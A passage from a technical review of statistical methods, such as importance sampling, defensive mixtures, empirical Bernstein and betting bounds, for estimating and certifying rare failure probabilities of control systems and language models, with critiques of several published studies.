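2. Estimate g(w) with a flexible mixture of truncated normal distributions for most of the weights and a generalised Pareto distribution for the largest. The number of weights in the tail follows the same rule as in Pareto smoothing. If both densities are differentiable, their derivatives can help to determine the tail index.
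3. Compute the integral numerically on a grid.
4. Repeat the integration with many random draws from the fitted models' posterior distributions, and use the spread of the results as the interval.

Yao and Tikhonov tested the intervals with a normal target and a narrower normal proposal in 32 dimensions, a case where the tail index is known. They compared their method with self-normalised and Pareto-smoothed importance sampling. With 10,000 draws and k = 0.25, all three had approximately the right coverage. At k = 0.75, the intervals from self-normalised and Pareto-smoothed sampling were severely overconfident, while the new method's coverage stayed close to the stated level.

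They also computed the interval score of the 90% intervals at several sample sizes. This score is the width of the interval plus, if the interval misses the true value, 20 times the distance between them, so lower is better. At k = 0.25 the three methods scored similarly. At k = 0.75 the new method was clearly best, and Pareto smoothing was better than self-normalisation but much worse than the new method.

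The test behind these results estimated the mean of the first coordinate, which is zero under both the target and the proposal. The weight in this test depends only on an input's distance from the centre. By symmetry, the first coordinate averages zero at every distance, so m(w) is zero for every w, and the integral is zero whatever the estimate of g(w). A method could therefore get the weights badly wrong and still produce results this good. At k = 0.75 the method probably did get them wrong, since the exp(D) rule requires about 10¹¹ draws for this problem.

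Yao and Tikhonov also estimated the tail probability that the first coordinate exceeds 2 in the same setting. Their method had a lower root mean squared error than the other two at k = 0.55 and 0.75, in 4 to 64 dimensions and with up to 10,000 draws. This is better evidence for rare-event work because the answer here depends on g(w). However, the true probabilities were about 9% and 16%, and Yao and Tikhonov did not report coverage for this task.

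### A fixed tail and a failure indicator

The posterior draws in step 4 vary the regression and the density of the smaller weights, but every draw uses the same fitted tail. The interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty in the tail index, which dominated the error of Peng's estimator in the table above.

The narrow-proposal example shows that the problem goes beyond the tail index. Every draw fails, so m(w) can be set to 1, leaving only the density to estimate. With one input dimension, the derivatives of the two densities determine the tail index exactly, so this calculation assumes that the method gets it right. For 1,000 draws at θ = 5, the posterior draws then vary only through the 906 smallest weights, and the 95% interval extends about 1.4% of p to either side. But the tail begins at the 95th-largest weight, which changes from sample to sample and gives the estimate a standard error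 of about 6% of p. By this rough calculation, the interval contains the true value only about a fifth of the time, even though the estimate is excellent.

The numerical integration can add another error. One of the schemes for which Yao and Tikhonov prove consistency stops at the largest observed weight. In this example, stopping there omits about a quarter of the mean, the same part that an ordinary sample misses.

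The method's smoothness assumptions apply to the densities and the weight function, so the outcome can be a failure indicator that jumps from 0 to 1. With many input dimensions, m(w) can still be smooth, because inputs with the same weight may lie on both sides of the boundary between success and failure. However, the consistency theorem for the full procedure assumes that outcomes have normal noise of known variance around m(w), which binary outcomes do not have. The method also does not yet cover discrete inputs or limited supports, so it cannot be applied to texts or to proposals that produce only failures.

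The regression also has to extrapolate m(w) to weights where there are no data. In the missed-region example, m(w) is 1 for weights below 0.011, 0 for weights up to about 730,000, and 1 again beyond that. The largest of 10,000 weights is typically below 1,000, and about a quarter of the target distribution has larger weights than any in the sample. If the fitted curve stays at zero there, the estimate is 0.00135, half the true value. If it returns to a prior guess that half of unseen inputs fail, the estimate rises to about 0.12, so the prior can determine almost the whole estimate when failures are rare. Yao and Tikhonov acknowledge that the regression relies on its prior where draws are few and may be very uncertain there.

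## Intervals guaranteed by bounded weights, and plain sampling as the alternative

The methods so far assume something about weights larger than any in the sample. A tester can avoid this assumption by choosing a proposal that cannot produce large weights. When failures are rare, though, this approach needs so many draws that counting failures in a plain sample often gives a better guarantee.

### Mixing the target into the proposal

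A defensive mixture draws each input from the target distribution with probability 1 − α, and otherwise from a surrogate distribution aimed at the failures. If the surrogate has density q_s, the proposal has density

q(x) = α q_s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

This is never less than (1 − α) p(x), so

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) ≤ 1/(1 − α).

If half of the draws come from the target, no weight exceeds 2. The average weight of a real failure, w̄, is therefore also at most 2, so by Owen's identity the variance is at most about twice that of plain Monte Carlo, however bad the surrogate is. Hesterberg described such mixtures in 1995, and Kim and colleagues use one for language models.

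In the missed-region example, suppose half of the 10,000 draws come from the target and half from the normal proposal with mean 3. The 5,000 target draws contain about seven failures below −3 on average, and only 0.1% of runs contain none. The estimate has a relative standard error of 19%, the same as plain Monte Carlo with 10,000 draws, because the failures below −3 contribute nearly all of the variance. If the system failed only above 3, the mixture would raise the relative standard error from 1.8% with the proposal alone to just 2.8%.

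Bounding the weights does not make the normal interval reliable. With about seven heavy failures per run, the interval contains the true value in about 90% of runs, and most of the intervals that miss are too low. In the narrow-proposal example at θ = 5, an equal mixture makes the variance finite, and a 10% standard error takes 835,000 draws instead of ten million with plain Monte Carlo. But 1,000 draws from the mixture behave like 500 from the narrow proposal, because the other 500 almost never produce failures. The largest possible weight is 200,000p, far larger than any weight in such a sample, so coverage stays near one half.

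*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (Owen, 2014) shows that the variance is a convex function of the mixture shares and gives an algorithm that estimates the best shares from the sample. For a safety test, the target's share needs a fixed minimum, because the algorithm could stop drawing from the target if the sample contains no failures below −3.

The protective component can also be some other distribution. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) mixes a learned density with a fixed density that is positive everywhere, and bounds the variance under conditions on the tails. These conditions are enough for error bounds, but they don't give a known maximum weight unless the ratio of the target density to the fixed density has a known maximum.

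*A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) estimates only the part of the integral where the weight stays below a threshold, assuming the rest is negligible. It reports much better accuracy than a defensive mixture. In the missed-region example, this method would leave out the failures below −3, since the weights are largest there. It makes no allowance for the omitted part, whereas Bottou and colleagues do when they clip weights.

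### The empirical Bernstein bound

With a known maximum, a tester can compute an upper limit for p that is valid at every sample size. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved the standard result for n independent values between 0 and 1. Let L = ln(2/δ), and let s be the sample standard deviation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

mean ≤ average + s√(2L/n) + 7L/(3(n − 1)).

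The proof combines two inequalities, each of which may fail with probability δ/2. Bennett's inequality gives an upper limit that depends on the true standard deviation σ:

mean ≤ average + σ√(2L/n) + L/(3n).

The other inequality gives an upper limit for σ itself:

σ ≤ s + √(2L/(n − 1)).

The known maximum limits how much rare values can add to the variance, which makes an upper limit for σ possible. Substituting this limit for σ adds at most 2L/(n − 1), and 2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

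For rare failures, estimating the variance can widen the interval substantially, because the last term often dominates and six sevenths of it come from the uncertainty about σ. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the widening as relatively small, and mentions a later improvement that replaces n − 1 by n in the last term.

Dietrich, Krasowski, Flovik and Arcak extended the bound to weighted failures in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. Weighted failures lie between 0 and W = 1/(1 − α), so the tester divides them by W, applies the bound, and multiplies the result by W again:

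p ≤ p̂ + s√(2L/N) + 7WL/(3(N − 1)).

Here N is the number of draws and s is the sample standard deviation of Z. The theorem as stated in the paper places W differently, but its proof gives this formula. The term with W, the range term, remains even if every observed Z is zero.

### Cruise control and a quadrotor

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated control systems. For each system, they wanted to know how often the controller would violate its specification from a set of starting conditions where it was supposed to meet it. They trained a classifier to find the region where failures occur, enclosed that region in a polytope, and used the enclosed set for the surrogate.

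In the cruise-control problem, a car must brake without hitting the car ahead. The set of starting conditions was based on an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², but the simulated car reached only 3 m/s². A plain sample of 10⁸ runs gave an estimated failure probability of 0.00845. The weighted bound approached this value at a rate close to 1/N, while an exact binomial bound from plain draws approached it at about 1/√N and fluctuated more. The choice of α made hardly any difference.

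The faster 1/N rate is temporary and lasts only while the range term dominates the bound. As long as the proposal includes the target, the variance of Z stays above zero, so the bound must eventually converge at 1/√N too. With α = 0.5, 95% confidence and a perfect surrogate, the range term would dominate up to about 570,000 draws in this problem.

The quadrotor must stay below 1.5 m for five seconds, and above 0.92 m after the first second. With α = 0.15, a million draws and a permitted error probability of 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound on the failure probability was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. With 85% of the draws from the target, the formula puts the bound at least 0.0002 above the estimate, even if the surrogate matches the failures perfectly. The reported 0.0138 is therefore as low as rounding allows, which is slightly surprising because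 the learned region missed some of the failures.

### The price for rarer failures

Both systems fail in about 1% of cases. For a failure probability near 10⁻⁵, the range term makes the bound much less attractive. With W = 2 and 95% confidence it is

7 · 2 · ln(40)/(3N) = 17.2/N,

so it falls to 10⁻⁵ only after 1.7 million draws. In plain Monte Carlo, n draws without a failure give an exact upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3.0/n, which reaches 10⁻⁵ after 300,000 draws.

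| Method, if no failure appears | Draws for a 95% upper limit of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling, exact binomial limit | 300,000 |
| Equal mixture, best possible limit | 600,000 |
| Equal mixture, empirical Bernstein bound | 1.7 million |
| Equal mixture, Hoeffding's inequality | 60 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality does worst because it uses only the range of Z and ignores the variance.

The equal mixture needs at least 600,000 draws, whichever inequality is used. If failures occur where the surrogate has zero probability, only draws from the target can find them, and a mixture of 600,000 draws contains just 300,000 of those. The tester can reach this minimum by drawing exactly half of the inputs from the target and applying the exact binomial limit to that half alone.

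The mixture does better when failures are more common. Even with a surrogate so good that the variance is negligible, the empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than the exact binomial limit only when a plain sample of the same size would contain at least about 90 failures. A plain sample of a million quadrotor runs would contain about 13,700. At p = 10⁻⁵, a plain sample would need nine million draws to contain about 90.

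### Betting on the mean

Part of the gap between 600,000 and 1.7 million draws comes from the inequality, and other intervals for bounded data can narrow that gap. Voráček and Orabona (2025), in *STaR-Bets*, observe that empirical Bernstein bounds are loose in small samples because they favor a simple formula over tightness. Even in very large samples, their 95% upper limit lies 2.72 standard errors above the estimate, compared with 1.645 for a one-sided normal limit.

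Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a tighter method. Let X = Z/W, which lies between 0 and 1. To test whether the mean of X could be m or higher, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the values will be lower. Before each draw the gambler chooses a number ℓ between 0 and 1/(1 − m), using only earlier draws. The draw then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

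1 + ℓ(m − X).

If the true mean is at least m, the expected wealth never grows, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. A wealth of 20 therefore excludes m at 95% confidence. The tester runs this game for every m, and the upper limit is the smallest value above which every m is excluded. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases with particular betting strategies.

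If every X is zero and the gambler always bets the maximum, each draw multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m). After n draws, every m above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is excluded, which is the exact binomial limit. Multiplying by W = 2 gives 6.0/n, the best possible limit in the table. But a gambler who bets the maximum loses everything the first time X is 1, so a practical strategy must bet less.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also use the game to construct a confidence sequence, which, like Mineiro's lower limit, is valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. This works because, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is also at most 5%. A tester can therefore stop as soon as the upper limit is low enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size, because the tester gets many chances to stop at a misleadingly low estimate.

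For a sample size fixed in advance, Voráček and Orabona adjust each bet to the number of draws left and the factor by which the wealth must still grow. When they adjusted the bets behind Hoeffding's inequality this way, the new test rejected every value the old one did and sometimes more, so the interval never became wider. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, chose bets that imitate the most powerful test for normal data. Their interval is valid at every sample size, and for independent draws its width approaches that of the normal interval. In simulations, it was narrower than Voráček and Orabona's STaR-Bets interval for all nine distributions tested once n was large enough.

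A variant that randomises the final threshold gives an even narrower interval. The fixed threshold still seems preferable for a published safety claim, because with a random threshold two testers with the same data would report different limits, and one tester could randomise again without disclosing it.

The betting interval of Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also doesn't require independent draws, which the empirical Bernstein proof assumes. Each value must lie between 0 and 1 and have the same mean given all earlier values. Adaptive importance sampling satisfies this if the tester weights each draw by the proposal that produced it and always keeps the target's share at 1 − α or more. The tester can then refit the surrogate as often as they like and still use all the draws. The minimum is still 600,000 draws.

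### Exact intervals from plain sampling

Plain sampling needs no surrogate and no bound on the weights. If s of n draws fail, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure probability is the value at which s or fewer failures would occur with probability 5%. For rare failures, this limit is approximately a constant divided by n.

| Failures observed | Exact 95% upper limit | Draws for an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ |
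|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1.7 million |
| 30 | 40.7/n | 4.1 million |

The empirical Bernstein bound needs 1.7 million draws to give an upper limit of 10⁻⁵ when no failure appears. A plain sample of that size could contain ten failures and still give the same limit.

A tester should plan for some failures. A system with p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ meets the requirement of 10⁻⁵, but 300,000 draws would contain at least one failure 78% of the time.

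*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) compares several intervals for plain samples. Bai and Lam argue that plain sampling is worth considering because learned systems can be too complicated for an importance-sampling scheme with guarantees, and computing power is now plentiful. They also consider sampling until a fixed number of failures has occurred, which sets the relative error in advance at roughly one divided by the square root of that number, whatever p is.

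The table gives the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals at p = 10⁻⁶, from 100,000 repetitions. The Wilson interval is a normal interval that uses the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at the estimate. When n is fixed, the first column gives the expected number of failures.

| Failures | Normal, fixed n | Wilson, fixed n | Exact, fixed n | Normal, fixed failures | Wilson, fixed failures | Exact, fixed failures |
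|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.870 | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.950 |
| 30 | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.946 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.950 |

As with heavy-tailed weights, the normal interval here covers p less often than it should because low estimates come with small standard errors. With five expected failures, 12.5% of the intervals lie entirely below p and only 0.5% lie entirely above it.

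When sampling stops after a fixed number of failures, the normal interval appears to do very well, and Bai and Lam consider it reliable from about 30 failures. However, it still falls entirely below p more often than entirely above it. The two shares, calculated from the distribution of the number of draws, are 4.3% and about 0.05% after five failures, and about 3.4% and 1.4% after 30. A tester who needs only an upper limit should therefore use the exact one here too.

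They recommend the exact interval when the stated coverage must hold and the Wilson interval otherwise. They also derived intervals from Chernoff's inequality and the Berry–Esseen theorem, mainly to measure how far the normal interval is from a valid one. The valid Berry–Esseen upper limit is larger than the normal one, but the difference, relative to the estimate, shrinks in proportion to one over the number of failures. So the normal limit is roughly the right size even where its coverage is poor. Neither new interval is practical. When the number of failures is fixed, the explicit Berry–Esseen interval requires about 740,000 failures at 95% confidence.

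Stopping after a fixed number of failures also means that the number of draws isn't known in advance. Thirty failures take about 30 million draws at p = 10⁻⁶ and three billion at 10⁻⁸. A tester who stops early because the budget has run out has followed neither design, so the standard formulas no longer apply exactly, though a confidence sequence would remain valid.

### When the weighted failures have a much smaller limit

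Importance sampling regains its advantage when a tester can prove that failures occur only where the weights are small. The bound needs a maximum only for Z, which is 0 for inputs that cannot fail, however large their weight w.

Suppose a proof shows that all failures lie in a region with target probability 10⁻⁴. The tester can then draw from the target restricted to that region, where every weight is 10⁻⁴. If less than 10% of the inputs in the region fail, p is below 10⁻⁵, and 29 draws without a failure show this at 95% confidence.

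The next table compares typical 95% upper limits from 10,000 draws in the missed-region example. The last row uses an equal mixture of normal proposals with means 3 and −3. It also assumes a proof that no input between −2 and 2 fails, which limits Z to 0.45.

| Sampling method and upper limit | Fails above 3 only, p = 0.00135 | Fails on both sides, p = 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposal, normal limit | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
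| Equal mixture with the target, empirical Bernstein | 0.0032 | 0.0058 |
| Plain sampling, exact binomial limit | 0.0021 | 0.0037 |
| Proposals on both sides, with proof, empirical Bernstein | 0.0018 | 0.0032 |

The original proposal gives the lowest limit in both columns, but its limit in the second column is wrong. The limit with the proof is the lowest of the three valid ones.

The gain is modest here but much larger for rarer failures. Suppose a standard normal input causes a failure when it exceeds 4.265, so that p = 10⁻⁵, and the tester can prove that no lower input fails. A normal proposal with mean 4.265 then gives failures weights of at most 11p, and about 5,000 draws bring the empirical Bernstein limit within 10% of p. Plain sampling would need about 30 million draws to get that close. An equal mixture of the proposal and the target would need 17 million for the range term alone.

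### An upper bound from an outer set

Arief and colleagues developed a way to get such a proof for black-box systems. Their upper bound is the probability of a larger set that certainly contains every failure. The method depends on orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, so does every input at least as large in every coordinate. In a driving test, for example, the coordinates might measure how hard the car ahead brakes at successive moments.

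Under this assumption, if an input in the positive quadrant is safe, so is every input in the box between it and the origin.

1. Collect safe and failing inputs with any search method. The union of the boxes below the safe inputs is then certainly safe.
2. Train a neural network to separate failures from safe inputs, then lower its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The rest is the outer set, which contains all failures.
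3. Find every dominating point of the outer set by repeated integer programming, as Bai and colleagues did for the digit classifier, but continue until the search is complete.
4. Draw from a mixture of distributions shifted to these points and estimate the probability of the outer set. This step needs no further runs of the system.

The weights stay small because the mixture covers every dominating point. For a standard normal input and a proposal shifted to a dominating point at distance b from the origin, the weight is exp(−b²/2) at that point and smaller everywhere in the half-space beyond it. With K equally likely components, no weight in the outer set exceeds K times the largest value of exp(−b²/2) among the dominating points. This bound no longer holds if the mixture omits a dominating point, as in the missed-region example.

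The resulting guarantee, called a relaxed efficiency certificate, limits only underestimation. With a stated probability, the estimate is at least (1 − ε)p, but it may be far above p. The required number of draws grows only as a power of ln(1/p). The certificate describes how the sample size must grow, so it does not provide a 95% upper limit for a particular sample, but the weight limit lets us compute one with the empirical Bernstein bound.

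Arief and colleagues ran a test with two-dimensional normal inputs, using 10,000 draws for learning and 20,000 for estimating failure probabilities, some of them 4 × 10⁻²⁴ or smaller. Their upper and lower bounds always enclosed the true value. A standard adaptive method with a single normal proposal found only one of the two dominating points and underestimated the probability by about 50%, though its reported relative error was usually below 5%. The same method did well with two components.

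The bound is valid without the neural network, but the network makes it tighter. A simpler version takes everything outside the boxes as the outer set. In one illustration, that set's jagged boundary had 64 dominating points instead of two. The simpler version's upper bound was up to 100 times higher than the network's.

In the other test, an automated car followed a human-driven one whose acceleration changed at random 15 times in a minute. No crash occurred in 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs. The network's outer set had 42 dominating points in one setting, and the simpler version's had 5,644. Arief and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. However, the true rate is unknown, and they describe this problem only as close to monotone, so the proof does not strictly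 apply to it.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory from normal inputs to most light-tailed distributions. The upper bound holds no matter how few inputs the tester collects in the first step, but it is loose when there are few. In the original paper's analysis of this looseness, the term for gaps between the collected inputs shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) for n inputs in d dimensions. In 15 dimensions, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many inputs.

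Monotonicity is the harder requirement to meet for most learned systems. An image classifier may misclassify a digit at one noise level and classify it correctly at a higher one. A box below a safe input can then contain failures, so the supposed upper bound may be too low. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation of the inputs that makes the failure region monotone, but leave this for future work.

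## How published failure probabilities of learned systems state their uncertainty

A tester who mixes the target into the proposal can compute an interval with a guarantee. Kim and colleagues use such a mixture for language models, but they report the normal-approximation interval and check its coverage by experiment. The other studies discussed here report less about the uncertainty of each estimate, partly because they aim to compare methods rather than certify a system.

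### Three language models on templated arithmetic

Kim and colleagues generate their school mathematics problems from nine templates, each of which produces roughly 100,000 problems. A model answers each problem K times, with K between 4 and 24, and fails if its most common answer is wrong or tied with another.

The proposal fills in each blank independently and starts uniform. Kim and colleagues then adjust it over ten rounds with the cross-entropy method. In each round they draw between 500 and 100,000 problems, compute how the weighted failures are distributed over the values of each blank, and move the proposal a tenth of the way towards that distribution. After ten rounds, the uniform distribution still makes up 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the proposal for each blank. Finally, they replace 10%, 30% or 50% of the proposal with the target, which limits the weights to 10, 3.3 or 2.

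Importance sampling works best when failures are concentrated in a few inputs. In one template, about a farmer with some number of hectares and some number of fruits on each, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures with 16 votes involve the product 35 × 43. That product occurs in one problem out of 540, but ten rounds of fitting can raise its share to about 40% of the draws. For this template, plain Monte Carlo needed 156 times as many inferences as importance sampling to get an interval of the same width. The largest ratio for any other template was 16, and several were close to 1 or slightly below it.

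The inference counts are based on reusing the fitting draws for the final estimate, although the printed algorithm for the interval takes a new sample. Counting both samples would at most halve the gains.

The lowest failure rate in the paper, apart from cases with no failures, is 1.70 × 10⁻⁴ ± 0.12 × 10⁻⁴, for gpt-oss-20b with 24 votes. This is an accuracy of 99.983%, well short of the "five nines" in the title. The estimate comes from a million draws with a 10% share of the target. The normal interval has an upper limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, while the empirical Bernstein limit for the same data and confidence would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. A million plain draws with 170 failures would give an exact upper limit of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, so importance sampling gives a tighter limit here only if the normal interval can be trusted.

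Kim and colleagues give a relative standard error for every setting, but they don't report the effective sample size, the tail index, or the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weighted failure. The tail index matters less because the weights have a low maximum. The largest failure's share would still be informative, because when 10% of the samples are drawn from the target distribution, a failure outside the learned pattern can have a far larger weight than a typical one.

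### How precisely 100 repetitions measure coverage

Kim and colleagues count a gain only if at least 98 of the 100 repeated intervals contain the reference value, so the measured coverage is within one percentage point of 99%.

If the true coverage is c, the standard error of the measured coverage from R repetitions is √(c(1 − c)/R). For c = 0.99 and R = 100 this is one percentage point, as large as the permitted deviation. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing:

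| True coverage of the "99%" interval | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 99% | 92% |
| 98% | 68% |
| 97% | 42% |
| 95% | 12% |
| 90% | 0.2% |

The check reliably rejects intervals that miss the reference value ten times as often as they should, but it passes many that miss two or three times as often as they should. If 98 of 100 intervals contain the reference value, the exact 95% interval for the true coverage runs from 93.0% to 99.8%. If all 100 contain it, the lower limit is still only about 96.4%.

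Choosing among settings weakens the check further. Kim and colleagues try many combinations of fitting and evaluation sample sizes, then compute the gain from the passing combinations with the narrowest intervals relative to the resources they use. If ten combinations each have a true coverage of 95% and their tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 72%. This selection tends to favour intervals that are too narrow, because they look efficient.

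Ten thousand repetitions would reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points without further model calls, because Kim and colleagues drew every sample from stored model answers. It is also unclear whether they fitted a new proposal for each of the 100 sample sets. If they did not, the measured coverage leaves out the variation from fitting.

The larger obstacle for other testers is that this check requires knowing the failure rate well enough to measure coverage, and a tester who knows it that well has no need to estimate it. The published gains show how much importance sampling can save when the interval is roughly valid, but they do not help a tester tell whether the interval will be roughly valid in a new problem.

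The sets of possible test problems were also small. For the gain of 156, the reported precision implies about 650,000 draws, but the template has only 81,000 possible problems. Few failures could go unsampled, so the experiment hardly tests for the kind of error in the missed-region example.

### A reference value from stored answers

The reference value comes from a billion plain draws, so its sampling error is small, about 0.1% of the failure rate when that rate is 10⁻³. But these draws also come from the stored answers, which number 16 per problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 32 for Gemini and 40 for gpt-oss. Kim and colleagues simulate a vote by picking K of the stored answers at random, with replacement. They consider the stores large enough to approximate new answers.

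The approximation can be poor for rare failures. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 10% of the time and is otherwise right. A vote over 16 new answers fails about 0.006% of the time. If the votes are drawn from a store of 16 answers instead, the failure rate averages about 0.4% across all possible stores, about 70 times as high. The average is higher because some stores happen to contain four or five wrong answers, and failed votes are no longer rare when drawing from those stores.

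The effect on a whole template depends on how many problems have a moderate error rate. The coverage check is unaffected, because the estimate and the reference refer to the same stored answers. However, the intervals do not account for the difference between the stored answers and the live model that people use.

### Templates without failures

Some pairs of model and template had no failures. With none to learn from, the algorithm leaves the proposal uniform, so the draws are plain Monte Carlo samples and the exact binomial interval applies. Kim and colleagues give it as 0 to 5.30 × 10⁻⁶, which is much better than the zero-width interval the normal formula would give.

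The upper limit matches a million independent draws without a failure, at 99% confidence. But the appendix describes these pairs as having no failures in the full store of 100,000 problems, and drawing a million times from that store does not amount to a million tests of the model. If each stored problem counts as one test, the limit is about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times higher. (The several answers stored for each problem add some information, so the best limit for the live model may lie in between.)

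### Rare outputs of small language models

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), gives no confidence intervals for individual estimates. In it, Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input makes a small language model rank a particular token first. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random English words. For each model and distribution, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had roughly 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000) to estimate each token's probability.

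They tried two importance-sampling methods. One samples each input token independently, favouring tokens that, according to the gradient, raise the model's score for the target token. It draws 256 batches of 256 inputs, adjusts the proposal after each batch, and averages the batch estimates equally. The adjustments do not bias the result because each batch is weighted using the proposal that generated it.

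The other method uses a Markov chain that favours inputs with a high score for the target token, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. Its proposal density is known only up to a constant, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same draws, so the result is a self-normalised estimate. If the chain rarely visits ordinary inputs, the sum of the weights is too small and the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated the constant made little difference in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

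They scored the estimates against the known probabilities. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, the Itakura–Saito loss is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits a safety test, where an estimate that is too low is the worse error. But the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and many estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. They fitted a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution, leaving out the token being scored. A tester who did not already know the probabilities could not make this correction.

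The errors were large even with the correction. The Markov-chain method's average loss was 1.5 to 1.7 for the three models, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 for the best constant guess. An estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high would have a loss of 1.5.

The plots show bands of one standard error around the average loss. The bands describe how much a method's performance varies across the eight input distributions, not how uncertain any single estimate is. They suit Wu and Hilton's purpose, which was to compare the methods, but they would not help someone who has one estimate and no reference value.

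### A second look at the same benchmark

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined these models and probabilities and found that both importance-sampling methods often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their alternative loss stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no correction based on the known probabilities. A parameter sets how much more heavily the loss penalizes underestimates than overestimates, and the ranking of the methods changes with this parameter.

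They also examined the reference values. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to appear about four times in 2³² inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. For a token seen exactly four times, the exact 95% interval runs from about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹. With a single token this rare, one therefore cannot judge whether a method is accurate to within a factor of two, but can still detect much larger errors.

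Their results include a good test of agreement between runs, in which they ran two methods five times on each of 264 cases. Their own method moves a population of internal activations towards the rare output in stages. The other, an earlier method by Wu and Hilton, recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent. Neither is importance sampling, and both rely on approximations that extra runs cannot correct.

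In every setting, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.3. The standard deviation of the errors across tokens was between 0.6 and 3.1 on the same scale, a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance of the logarithmic error, so an interval based on the spread of the five runs would have been far too narrow for most tokens.

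Parulekar and Liu's own method uses a Markov chain, and a standard check is whether the chain accepts about 57% of proposed moves. This check was no more helpful, because the acceptance rate was close to 57% even in runs whose estimates were more than 1,000 times too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute these errors mainly to the distribution they fitted to the activations, and they present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

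### Harmful answers to a fixed question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's random answers to a fixed question are harmful. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its internal activations shifted to make refusals less likely. They choose the proposal's settings on a tenth of the questions, then draw 1,000 answers for each of 313 harmful requests and compare the estimates with 10,000 plain draws. They report that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws.

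Angell and colleagues also mix the original model into the proposal, but at every token instead of once for the whole answer. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, the weight of one token is at most 2, but the weight of a 100-token answer can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. In Kim and colleagues' method, a share of one half limits the weight of the entire input to 2. Angell and colleagues also return to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, which helps more than the mixing. If they return after ten tokens, the limit falls to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

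The comparison with plain sampling becomes weak for rare harms. When ten of the 10,000 answers from plain sampling are harmful, the exact 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (A footnote in the paper gives the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, evidently a misprint.) Angell and colleagues leave out questions for which none of the 10,000 answers was harmful, which excludes 73% of the questions for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

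Leaving out questions with no observed harmful answers also distorts the remaining reference values. If harmful answers to a question have a true probability of 10⁻⁵, the question stays in the comparison only about 10% of the time, and its reference value is then at least 10⁻⁴. A correct importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low.

The smallest published estimates are far too small for this comparison to check. A table of examples lists 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one question, without an interval, and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Phi-4 may be that sensitive to wording, or the shifted model may have missed the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 would give to the original question. By Markov's inequality, the first estimate supports a 95% lower limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ but no useful upper limit. Even 10,000 harmless answers sampled directly from Phi-4 would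 give a 95% upper limit of only 3.0 × 10⁻⁴.

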